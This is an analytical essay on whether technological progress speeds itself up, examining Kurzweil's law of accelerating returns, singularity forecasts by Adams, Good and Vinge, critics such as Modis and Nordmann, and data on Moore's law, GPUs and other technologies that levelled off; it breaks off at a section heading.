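# Does technological progress have its own momentum? Accelerating returns, the singularity and their critics

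## What it means to say that progress speeds itself up

The technological singularity is a predicted period of change so fast that human affairs could not continue as before. Most versions of the prediction involve superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The prediction builds on an older and broader idea that each generation of tools helps people make the next one sooner, so progress speeds up. People who hold this view often speak of technology's momentum, and some conclude that a singularity will eventually come whatever anyone does. Critics doubt nearly every step of this argument. Some point to technologies that improved quickly and then levelled off, others to the growing number of researchers that each advance seems to require, and others object to treating progress as a force at all.

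### From coal to computers

In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) used coal to measure the progress of society. He estimated that the usable power from the world's coal output roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower for a crossing, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no such figures for the centuries before 1800 and chose whatever doubling period was convenient.

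Five years later, Adams (1909) made much bolder claims on much less evidence in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He divided history into phases of thought and supposed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. He started from an arbitrary 6, which gives 36 for the many thousands of years that he called the Religious Phase, 1,296 for the Mechanical Phase of 1600 to 1900, and about 1.7 million for the twentieth century, which he considered equivalent to "a straight line to infinity". He dated the phases by applying the rule in reverse, so that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, the next would last about seventeen and a half years and the one after that about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran on to 2000, thought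 would reach that limit in about 2025.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, present the straight line and the year 2025 as a single forecast that grew out of coal statistics. In Adams's text, both follow from the rule of squares, which he assumed for convenience and which gives different dates depending on the unit of time. Counted in years, the square root of 300 is about seventeen years. Counted in months, the same period is 3,600, and its square root is 60 months, or five years. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay.

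The word *singularity* entered the discussion through a mathematician's obituary of his friend and colleague. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers often attribute these words to von Neumann, but they are Ulam's paraphrase. The preceding sentence directly quotes von Neumann, who wondered whether people might one day lose interest in science.

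The British statistician I. J. Good wrote about intelligent machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which neither Adams nor von Neumann, as far as Ulam's account goes, had been thinking about. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

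Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern meaning. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, whose key passage is reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction entry *Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past. He compared it to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He had noticed that novelists could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow things down. Ten years later, Vinge (1993) argued for the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

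The inventor Ray Kurzweil returned to the long historical view in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He claimed that evolutionary processes, including technology, advance at an exponentially rising rate, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence and predicted it for 2045. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

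### Three claims that share a word

By the 2000s people were using the word "singularity" for at least three things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) supported, sorted them into schools. One school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change accelerates along a smooth curve, which forecasters can extend to predict when advances will come. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what happens after minds smarter than ours arrive. Good's school, which includes Yudkowsky himself, holds that the essential feature is the loop in which intelligence improves intelligence.

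Any of these could be true without the others. Suppose that engineers never manage to build a machine that can design machines. Better instruments and software could still help them work faster decade after decade, and progress would then accelerate as Kurzweil claims, without the explosion Good described. Or suppose that technology in general has stagnated for fifty years when one laboratory builds Good's machine. An explosion could still follow, because his argument does not rely on any historical trend.

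Vinge's horizon requires neither the long acceleration nor the explosion, because a single superhuman machine that could not improve itself any further would still make decisions that no human could foresee. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. To know where it will move, a person would have to play at its level. The example also shows the limit of the point, since a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Kurzweil, who makes many claims about life after the singularity, openly disagrees with Vinge. He believes that human powers of abstraction are good enough to make such claims meaningful.

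Yudkowsky argued that the claims support one another in their modest forms but tend to conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts Vinge's view that no one can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's view, because progress should depart from the old curve once faster minds take over the research.

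The word "explosion" tends to hide a gap in Good's argument. A machine that designs a better machine starts a sequence of improvements, but that sequence can fizzle out. If each gain is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, even if the gains never stop. Yudkowsky used the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction to state the missing condition, that each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten improvements, while at 1.1 it keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Whether AI research meets this condition has to be settled by evidence, not by the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

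People still confuse the meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is close to Kurzweil's sense of the word but not to Vinge's. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds there would be only "a glut of technical riches", and no singularity.

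### Kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a curve, and people use "exponential" for several different shapes. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. Super-exponential growth has doubling times that keep shrinking, and it eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is a type of super-exponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called a mathematical singularity. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a limit.

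Every quantity in the table starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 per decade and the exponential one doubles each decade. The super-exponential one doubles in the first decade, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third, and so on. The hyperbola reaches infinity in year 60, and the S-curve levels off toward 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential (always finite) | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
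|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 3 | 14 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | 6 | 24 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | about 2.1 million | infinite | 39 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,024 | about 36 quadrillion | no value | 91 |

For the first thirty years, an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell the S-curve from the exponential, but by year 100 the S-curve has reached 91 and the exponential 1,024. The hyperbola grows slowly at first and only catches up with the straight line in year 50, yet ten years later its formula has no finite value. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 30 years, the second 15 and the third seven and a half, and the endless series of intervals adds up to 60 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so even growth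 that has closely followed a hyperbola must depart from it before that date.

A technological singularity need not involve a mathematical one. Kurzweil believes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which is super-exponential, but he says explicitly that growth rates stay finite. His singularity is "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", as it would look to people with present-day minds. A pure exponential, however, has no such phase, because its doubling time is constant. Where it seems to turn upward depends on how much of it the graph includes. The bend seems to come in the fourth or fifth decade if the exponential column is plotted only to year 50, but those same decades look flat if it is plotted to year 100. If doubling times shrank, later decades would differ in kind from earlier ones, but no particular year would stand out on a curve that stays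 finite.

### What momentum can mean

In physics, a body with momentum keeps moving at the same speed until something acts on it. Writers on technology use the word more broadly, in three senses. *Persistence* means that a measured trend tends to continue. *Feedback* means that progress makes further progress faster, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. *Inevitability* means that progress continues whatever people decide.

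A trend can persist without feedback, for example because companies raise their research budgets every year. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may have persisted partly in this way. Kurzweil quotes IBM's Randy Isaac, who sees the law as just "a set of industry expectations and goals", but disagrees with him. Feedback can also operate while a trend slows down, if each step is harder than the last by more than better tools can make up for. People can still control a process that feeds on itself, as operators do when they shut down the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

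Arguments for a singularity tend to begin with persistence and end with inevitability. Vinge's 1993 paper uses all three senses within a few pages. He began with persistence. Progress in computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for some decades, and largely on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He then turned to feedback, arguing that smarter entities would create still smarter ones, on a shorter time scale. Finally, he argued for inevitability, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it.

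The steady curve of hardware performance does not support the last claim. Vinge's reason for it was competition. He thought automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that whoever bans it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a political claim, so evidence for or against it would come from the history of treaties, rivalries and enforcement. Vinge did not treat the earlier steps as certain either. He allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, and that hardware performance might level off because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) is a whole talk about that possibility.

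Adams had made the same jump without an argument. He turned six decades of coal figures into a law that "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". Yet in the same chapter he considered that the human mind must reach its limits of growth if it behaved like a vegetable.

Some people expect a transformation without claiming that it is inevitable. Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong position, that the transformation is bound to come, from a weak one, that it is likely. Their example of the weak position is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it conditional on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought that both conditions would probably hold but that neither was guaranteed. The weak position is much easier to defend, and it leaves room for people to change course. It also suggests a test for the rest of the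 case, which is to ask whether each kind of evidence supports persistence, feedback or inevitability. The evidence includes charts of past progress, equations for self-feeding growth and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

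## Kurzweil's law and the historical charts behind it

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known attempt to quantify the idea that progress drives further progress. Kurzweil set it out in 2001 as a chain of premises about evolution, a term he uses for both biological evolution and the development of technology. The first premise is feedback, in which the more capable methods produced at one stage are used to create the next. He argues that progress therefore speeds up and that its benefits, such as speed or value for money, grow exponentially. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any particular method eventually runs out of potential, but Kurzweil expects a new one to take over.

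His example of the first loop is computer design. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), a restatement for the website Edge, he wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas their successors work on computers that fill in many details of the next generation. The same text uses "order" for what is supposed to grow, meaning how well information fits a purpose, which is survival for an organism and profit for a program that trades shares. More data does not mean more order, and a simpler theory can have more of it than a complicated one. The definition is reasonable, but it provides no scale for comparing a bacterium's genome with a trading program, so nobody can check whether any growth in order has been exponential.

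### Forty-nine machines

Computing offers much firmer evidence. Kurzweil took 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Doubling every two years multiplied speed per dollar by 256 between 1950 and 1966, while the older pace would have multiplied it by about 40.

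Instructions per second per dollar is a real unit, so critics who dispute which machines belong on the list can add others and redo the calculation. One of Kurzweil's illustrations is weaker than the data. He says the industry took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second per $1,000, and by 2001 was adding that much every day. Any exponential eventually reaches such a point, even if its doubling time never changes.

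The figures show that a trend persisted for most of a century, through very different kinds of hardware, but they cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of rising research budgets, which are part of Kurzweil's own second premise.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

The law's most quoted result, the 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, comes from a short calculation. Let the rate in 2000 count as one year of progress per calendar year, and let it double every decade, so that it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. If each decade gets credit for the rate at its end, the total is

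10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

That overstates the total, because the rate reaches each of those values only at the end of the decade. Continuous growth gives 10/ln 2 × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's claim that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years fits the same shortcut, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. With continuous growth, it would take about 30 years.

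According to *Ray Kurzweil*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, the next 90 years would bring as much change as the last 10,000 years, and the next 100 as much as the last 20,000. Half of the 100-year total would therefore come in the final decade, so the 20,000-year figure is mostly a claim about the 2090s.

Kurzweil also described this acceleration in a way that is easy to misread. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of progress in 2000, and that the next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes this as the start of a series of ever faster doublings and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress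 would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the successive intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and total progress stays finite at every date.

The ten-year doubling time is a more serious problem. If the rate doubled every fifteen years, the century would bring about 2,200 years of progress, and if every twenty, about 900. Kurzweil's estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time of a "rate of progress" that has no unit. He equates this rate with the rate of paradigm shifts, or changes of fundamental approach, and says that the time they take halves every decade.

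Kurzweil's own rough history suggests that the rate of progress doubled much more slowly over the long run than he forecasts. He writes that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years by 2001. That is between four and seven doublings in a thousand years, while his forecast assumes ten in a hundred. He would answer that the doubling has itself sped up, but then the evidence for a ten-year doubling time has to come from recent decades. For those he points to a chart of how long communication technologies, such as the telephone, television and the cell phone, took to reach mass use. The chart at least has a definite unit, years, but it measures how quickly people take up new products, which also depends on their incomes and on the networks already in place. It doesn't measure how much progress a technology such as the World Wide Web represents.

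### The countdown chart

To argue that the acceleration is very old, Kurzweil uses a chart he calls "Countdown to Singularity". It runs from the first life on Earth through the Cambrian explosion, the first humans, agriculture, writing and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The gap between milestones shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line, and Kurzweil takes this as proof of continual acceleration, with biological evolution leading directly into technology.

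One obvious complaint is that Kurzweil chose the milestones himself. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) points out that most of the biological ones lead toward human beings, as if evolution had been aiming at them. A history of beetles would have no reason to include the first hominids. The chapter also notes that the technological milestones omit gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railroad, among others. Kurzweil had anticipated this sort of complaint by plotting fifteen separate lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined points followed the same line, with more scatter.

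Fifteen lists are a good answer to the charge that one man picked events to suit himself, but they don't rule out a bias that all the list makers share. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks there is one. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he presented a striking pattern of his own. Counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, he placed the spread of modern humans out of Africa at 512 lifetimes, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, and so on by halves, down to personal computers and the web at half a lifetime. He then told readers not to trust the pattern too much, because he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see the end point, which might lead him to notice the events that fit and ignore the rest.

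Schmidhuber also imagined a historian in 1525. Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber's explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies, give equal amounts of memory to longer stretches of time the further back they look. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much room as the period between four and eight. Important events would therefore seem to crowd toward the present in any era.

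The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows why this kind of memory yields Kurzweil's straight line. Suppose a list maker spaces events evenly on a logarithmic timeline, so that each event is, say, half as long ago as the one before. The gap after an event from 1,000 years ago is then 500 years, and the gap after one from 100 years ago is 50. In general, if each event is *c* times as long ago as the previous one, the gap after an event of age *t* is (1 − *c*) × *t*. The gaps are therefore proportional to age, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

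The spacing does not have to be neat. In a hypothetical village founded 8,000 years ago, exactly one memorable thing has happened every year since, so its history does not accelerate. A chronicler wants to tell that history in nine events, starting with the founding and ending within living memory.

| Event (invented) | Years ago | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
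| Founding | 8,000 | 3,000 | 38% |
| First temple | 5,000 | 3,500 | 70% |
| Great flood | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Stone bridge | 900 | 600 | 67% |
| Plague | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| Watermill | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Railway station | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| School | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Clinic | 12 | – | – |

The gaps shrink from thousands of years to 28, although the village was equally eventful throughout. On Kurzweil's axes the eight points lie close to a straight line, and a line fitted to their logarithms accounts for about 97% of the variation. The shares in the last column are uneven, but logarithmic axes make differences of that size look small. There is also a limit to how high a point can be, because the next event on the list must happen before today, so no gap can be longer than the age of the event it follows.

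A complete list of popes, by contrast, would give a more or less flat line, because the gaps would be of roughly similar length in every century. The slope appears when someone covers an enormous span of time and still wants to include the recent past. History may still have accelerated, and hardly anyone doubts that tools changed more in the twentieth century than in a typical century of the Stone Age. But the chart can't show whether change sped up or people just remember less of the distant past.

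In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, the same arithmetic implied that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

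Kurzweil rejected the extension, first in an email to Drum and then in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He said that a logarithmic axis for time before the present cannot show the future, and that the charts are only meant to show that evolution has accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, but if the line cannot be extended, the chart cannot be used to predict the date of any future event. Gaps that shrink in proportion to the time remaining describe a hyperbola, not an exponential, and this hyperbola reaches infinity on whatever date the chart's author chose as the present.

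### Modis against Kurzweil

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, supplied much of the data for the charts and is one of their sharpest critics. He collected fifteen lists of events and grouped the events into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil used in his book. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis acknowledged that only twelve of the lists were independent. He had added the dates to one list himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the material was as weak as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

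Modis accepted that milestones had been arriving closer together but disputed what would follow. He assumed that every milestone is equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The "change" is therefore just the inverse of the gap between milestones and adds no new information, but it gave him a series to fit curves to. On an exponential curve, each milestone brings about twice as much change as the one before. The next ones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 they would be arriving every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. On an S-curve, the rate of change had peaked in the 1990s, and the next milestones would come in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

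Both curves fit the past about equally well. Modis preferred the S-curve, mainly because by 2012 there was still no obvious candidate for the milestone that the exponential predicted for 2009. About twenty years after his first forecasts, he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that none of the first three milestones on the exponential schedule had appeared. He thought the milestone that the S-curve predicted for around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and related fields. Large language models, which reached a mass public in late 2022, now look like a strong candidate. If they count, the milestone came too late for the exponential and about ten years too early for the S-curve.

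In his reply to Modis, printed with the 2012 chapter, Kurzweil accused him of attacking a straw man. Kurzweil's law is that basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, keep growing exponentially as one method replaces another, not that every exponential goes on forever. He dismissed Modis's examples of American economic output, car accidents, AIDS deaths and nuclear power as irrelevant because they are not information technologies.

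This is a fair defence of the law as it applies to computing, but it gives up much of what he had claimed before. The 2001 version covers every evolutionary process, and the milestone chart has very little to do with calculations per dollar. He also contradicts himself on output, since he wrote in 2005 that acceleration applies to everything from "the amount of human knowledge to the size of the economy". Vinge, who also replied to Modis, did not rely on the cosmic trend. He thought the critical question was how much computing power and what software a superhuman intelligence would need, and whether progress would get that far.

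Modis's own method has produced at least one poor forecast. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and concluded that it had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population. American use later passed 90%. Kurzweil objected that the number of users was the wrong measure because it was bound to saturate, but Modis also got the level of saturation badly wrong. He did allow that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth. But that allowance makes a ceiling only a pause of uncertain length, which is weak evidence against a prediction that growth will resume.

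At the end of his chapter, Modis conceded that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones. That explanation would undermine both forecasts. An acquaintance had told him he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years.

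### A grandmother's lifetime

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that technological progress had recently accelerated. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over the same years, child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it", but otherwise could point mainly to the growth of computing and the contraceptive pill.

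Kurzweil counts milestones, while Nordmann asks how much each one changed people's lives. Both could be right, because inventions might arrive faster and faster while each matters less. But Nordmann's list is as personal as Kurzweil's, and he drew it up in 2008, when smartphones were new and chatbots were still poor. His one statistic also favours the earlier period. If 100 children in every thousand die, an 80% fall in mortality saves 80 of them. A second 80% fall saves only 16, because only 20 deaths are left to prevent.

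His objection to careless extrapolation is stronger. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts projected that by 2020 these interfaces would be as fast as speech. The projection left out the intense concentration that users needed to send each bit, and a faster chip would not have removed that limit. Kurzweil agrees in principle that a forecaster must check whether a trend will hit a limit before extending it. He discusses physical limits at length in his case for computing, but he offers no such analysis for his forecast of 20,000 years of progress in general.

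### The law in 2024

Fisher and Severini describe how the law grew from a reflection on computer hardware into a claim about the purpose of the universe. In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a version much closer to the original, in which information technologies such as computing become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. The definition keeps the feedback premise but no longer mentions biological evolution. His main evidence is a chart of computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023.

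The new figures support exponential growth in computing power per dollar, but not Kurzweil's claim that the rate of growth is itself increasing. He says that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen or nineteen years, or one every sixteen or seventeen months. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking. Even if it had stayed at one year, eighteen years would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000. The two estimates use different sets of machines, so the comparison is rough. But Kurzweil describes the new chart as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time was roughly constant.

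## What happens when a technology reaches its limit

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends, and critics of Kurzweil's law often begin with this point. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil discussed this example in 2001 and accepted that each technology follows an S-curve. But he wrote that the successor technologies his law relies on can keep progress as a whole exponential for much longer.

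Kurzweil's main example is computing, for which he counts five methods. The US census of 1890 used electromechanical calculators. Codebreakers in the Second World War used machines built from relays, and CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election. The first space launches used computers made of separate transistors. The fifth method, and the only one Moore's law describes, is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Kurzweil forecast that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He expected computing to keep accelerating by a sixth method, circuits built in three dimensions.

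The argument depends on how often new methods arrive. Suppose each method improves performance about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before its gains level off. To keep performance doubling every two years, engineers need a new method every twenty years. If they find one only every forty years, the average doubling time rises to four years, and if they find none, progress stops. Kurzweil expected successors partly because of feedback from better tools, and partly because inventive people and changing markets keep supplying new options. Those are good reasons to expect people to look for a successor, but they don't guarantee that one exists or that people will find it in time.

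### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

If one technology doubles in performance every two years without limit, and another starts at the same pace but can never exceed 1,000 times its starting level, then after ten years they will have reached 32 and 31 times their starting levels. After 34 years, the first will have passed 131,000 times its starting level, but the second will have reached only 992.

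If *E* is the exponential and *L* the ceiling, the S-curve is *L* × *E* / (*L* + *E* − 1). The percentage by which it falls below the exponential is almost exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 3% of the ceiling it is 3% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is half the exponential's value. An observer whose measurements are off by 5% therefore can't detect the slowdown until the technology is at about a twentieth of its ceiling, which is roughly four doublings below it.

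This is as much a problem for the critics as for Kurzweil. They can't tell from the early data that a curve is about to bend, as Modis found when he predicted that internet use would level off sooner than it did. Evidence of a limit has to come from other facts, such as the size of an atom or the cost of a factory.

### Moore's law since 2001

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so for decades the number of components could also serve as a rough measure of improvements in speed and cost.

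Clock speed, cost per transistor and density have since stopped improving together. Clock speeds levelled off around 2000, according to Communications of the ACM, because faster chips produced more heat than they could withstand. The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports. Density kept up its pace for longer, but its growth has also slowed. In *Moore's Law, past and future*, a fit to the manufacturing generations from 1994 to 2002 gives a doubling of density every 2.2 years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC Reveals N2 Nanosheet Details* (2024) puts its density only 15% above that of the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC had introduced three years earlier. Doubling every two years would have raised density by about 180% over those three years.

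Kurzweil's date was therefore about right, although transistors are still far more than a few atoms wide. "2-nanometre" is the name of a process, not a measurement of the chip. The industry's shared roadmap once included a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 8 nanometres, or about forty silicon atoms, for 2028. That date is now 2033, according to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a blogger's review of their own 2021 forecasts.

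The harder part of the forecast was that computing would keep accelerating anyway, but improvement in general-purpose processors slowed. Vaclav Smil (2023), a scientist who writes about energy and the history of technology, estimated that the best ones improved by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, and less than 4% a year from 2015 to 2018.

Manufacturers first designed graphics processors to draw images, but the chips became the standard hardware for AI because they perform many simple calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Their speed in low-precision arithmetic grew by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.3 years. Launch prices also rose by 22.7% a year, so speed per dollar grew by about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years.

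Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports a faster rate for recent years. Since 2023, the computing performance that an average dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's underlying analysis puts the doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years and shows that progress was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

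Exponential growth outlasted the old pace of Moore's law, at least for AI, and Kurzweil deserves credit for predicting this in 2001. But the doubling time has not kept shrinking as he expected, and hardware has fallen far behind his schedule. He expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 works out at about 175,000 billion eight-bit operations per second for $1,000, which is less than a hundredth of his figure, or about a sixtieth after adjusting for inflation.

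Much of the growth also came from designing chips for a narrower task. Nvidia added circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers, and switched from 32-bit to faster but less exact 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, so its 49% does not include this gain. But 16 bits can be halved only four times before one is left. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the top chips have become slower since 2022 at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. Whether the exponential has continued may therefore depend on which arithmetic is measured.

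### Successors that came and successors that did not

Lighting is a clear case of one method replacing another. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Smil calculates that the light indoor lamps produced per unit of electricity rose 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014, a thirtyfold gain overall, as fluorescent tubes and then LEDs replaced incandescent bulbs. No future lamp can repeat that gain, because a lamp cannot give off more energy as light than it takes in as electricity.

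DNA sequencing fits Kurzweil's pattern better. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at existing speeds, but the project finished slightly early. Sequencing costs later fell abruptly when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments in parallel.

Solar cells have improved even more over a longer period, mostly without a new technology replacing the old one. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the cost of a watt of capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Most cells were still made of crystalline silicon at the end of that period, so the 2,330-fold fall shows how much a single method can improve.

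In 1958, passenger travel would have looked like an excellent example of succession, because steamships had replaced sailing ships, propeller aircraft had replaced ocean liners, and jets were replacing propeller aircraft. According to Smil's figures in IEEE Spectrum, intercontinental speeds rose by 5.6% a year, from 35 kilometres per hour in 1900 to 885 with the Boeing 707. The Boeing 787 flies only a few percent faster than the 707. If speeds had kept rising at the earlier rate, airliners would have reached about 34,000 kilometres per hour by 2025, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit.

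Concorde, a faster successor, carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a great deal of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. Airlines retired it and went back to the older speed. The limits that mattered were how much passengers would pay and how much noise people on the ground would tolerate, and better engineering tools do not automatically raise either.

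The crewed speed record is older still, set by the Apollo 10 astronauts at 24,791 miles per hour in May 1969. collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026) reports that the Artemis II crew came within 127 miles per hour of it on their way back from the Moon in April 2026. Gravity largely sets the speed of a capsule falling back from the Moon, and in 57 years no government had sent people to a more distant destination. The record is weaker evidence of a technical limit than it appears, since hardly anyone was trying to break it, but it does show that a trend can stop because people lose interest.

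Computing also has a case in which no successor technology has arrived. DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer, was once among the fastest-improving technologies on record. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that DRAM's cost per byte has been flat for more than a decade. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that "of course" he expected exponential growth in this kind of memory. He cannot dismiss this case as he dismissed Modis's example of car accidents, because his narrower law covers measures such as memory per dollar.

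### Naming the next method in advance

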